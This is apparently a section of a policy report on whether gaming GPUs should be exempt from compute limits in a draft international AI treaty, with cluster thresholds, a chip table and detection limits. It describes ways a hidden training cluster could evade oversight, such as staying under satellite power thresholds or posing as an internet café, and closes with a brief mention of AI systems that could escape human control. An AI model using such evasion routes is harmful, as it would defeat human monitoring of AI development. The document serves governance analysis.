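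Such a cluster would also be hard to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. Gaming cards use about twice as much power per H100e, so a warehouse of them would reach that threshold at about 5,000 H100e, half the computing power of an H100 data center. But 12,000 cards would still be at the edge of what satellites can find.

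Sales records are more useful for finding accelerators than for finding gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but only 15% to a particular facility. Nobody keeps comparable records for tens of millions of gamers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis and say further research should determine whether these chips could be used to break an agreement.

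The possible uses of a few thousand cards depend largely on which models are freely available. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of uncontrolled computing power to be tolerable, because chips with built-in protections would keep the weights of powerful models away from malicious users. But developers have already published the weights of many strong models, and Scher and colleagues accept in their draft treaty that nobody can now stop people from running them. The exemption is therefore much easier to defend for training new frontier models than for modifying or running existing ones.

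Even if small clusters turned out to be dangerous, Aarne and Petrie doubt that controls on new gaming cards would help. Hundreds of millions of uncontrolled cards would remain in use, and recalling them would be impractical. A rule for new cards would take years to cover most of those in use, because gaming cards sell at a nearly constant rate, whereas new shipments of accelerators soon exceed the old stock.

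Exempting gaming cards would reduce coverage only slightly at the export cutoff. Of the gaming cards in the table, only the RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 exceed that cutoff, and under the assumed sales mix such cards hold about 3% of the combined computing power of accelerators and gaming chips shipped in 2025. A lower cutoff of 0.12 H100e without an exemption would cover about 22 million desktop cards from that year alone, more than the total number of accelerators in Epoch's January table.

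*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the total size of an AI project. It limits its verification plans to uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, because a much lower threshold could be "impractically intrusive on consumer hardware". It also does not define "large-scale" by today's best chips, since consumers may be able to buy today's industry-only hardware in a few years.

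Gaming cards catch up with older data-center chips, but at an uneven pace. The RTX 4090 matched the A100's 8-bit speed about two and a half years after the A100's release. The fastest gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, had only 42% of the speed of the H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia more than doubled 8-bit speed between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4090, then raised it by just 27% for the RTX 5090. Another increase like the first would bring the next top card to almost exactly 1.0 H100e. At the slower pace, that would take until about 2033. No gaming card reaches the H100's level today, but a fixed cutoff at that level will probably need a consumer exemption at some point.

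### Counting clusters instead of chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits each group of chips outside monitored facilities to 16 H100e and 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total memory of 16 H100s. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, if data can pass between their host machines at more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task.

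Suppose someone fills a warehouse with 1,000 RTX 5080s. Each has a TPP of about 3,600, so an export-style cutoff of 4,800 covers none of them, and a cutoff of 1.0 H100e doesn't come close. Together they have

1,000 × 0.2275 = 228 H100e

and 16,000 gigabytes of memory. The cluster is 14 times over the treaty's computing limit and more than 12 times over its memory limit. At list prices, the cards would cost about $1 million.

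The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their 8-bit peak would need two years to reach that number, so they consider unmonitored groups of that size acceptable. The 1,000 gaming cards would reach it in about 51 days at the same efficiency, or in a little over three months at the halved rate for training. A per-chip cutoff would therefore miss a cluster that could complete a banned run within months.

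The next table shows how many chips it takes to exceed each limit. Whichever number is lower decides.

| Chip | To exceed the computing limit | To exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 |
| Google TPU v6e | 18 | 41 |
| Nvidia H20 | 107 | 14 |
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 5080 | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 5060 | 207 | 161 |

The memory limit closes the loophole that made the H20 so attractive under export rules, since 14 H20s count as a covered cluster. Because the treaty counts by cluster, it also covers Google's chips in the same way as Nvidia's. Scher and colleagues give the example of a pod of 32 TPU v6e chips, each slower than an H100.

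Covering slow chips brings in some groups of chips that have nothing to do with AI. An internet café with 161 gaming PCs would exceed the memory limit, because its cards are all in one building. A warehouse with about 900 recent iPhones might exceed the computing limit. The treaty's definition of AI chips includes hardware that people could effectively repurpose, so it's unclear whether either place would be exempt. The treaty would need an explicit exception for such places, and someone hiding a cluster might then try to disguise it as one of them.

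Scher and colleagues argue that hobbyists would rarely reach the limit, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But 38 RTX 5090s would also reach it, and they cost about $76,000 at list price. That is far more than a gamer spends, but a small company or a university lab could afford it and would then have to move its cards into a monitored building.

A limit on clusters is harder to enforce than a limit on individual chips. Regulators can enforce a per-chip rule through a handful of manufacturers, who know what they make and who buys it, but a cluster rule requires finding out where the chips end up. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 H100e are easy to find and those of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that anything below 100 may be quite difficult. The warehouse with 228 H100e falls in the uncertain range, and its cards would draw only about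 360 kilowatts, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as an agreement's permitted cluster size shrinks, finding hidden clusters fails before tracking new chips or monitoring known facilities does.

The treaty's commentary therefore says countries should make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above 1 H100e. It doesn't specify whether this threshold applies to each chip or to the whole purchase. No gaming card exceeds it alone, but three RTX 5090s together do. If the threshold applies to the whole purchase, sellers' records could help inspectors find clusters like the one in the warehouse.

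Better algorithms would make any of these limits less protective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100e would have to shrink to 0.6 H100e, less than two RTX 5090s, after three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms.

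Aarne and Petrie draw the opposite conclusion from the same trend. They argue that more efficient algorithms also help the developers with the most computing power, who should stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Rules would then need to cover only the frontier as it advances, and gaming cards could stay exempt even as they become more capable. The disagreement is about whether a given level of AI capability stays dangerous after stronger systems exist. Scher and colleagues believe it does for systems that could escape human control. If they are right, no exemption for consumer chips is safe for long unless algorithmic progress also slows.
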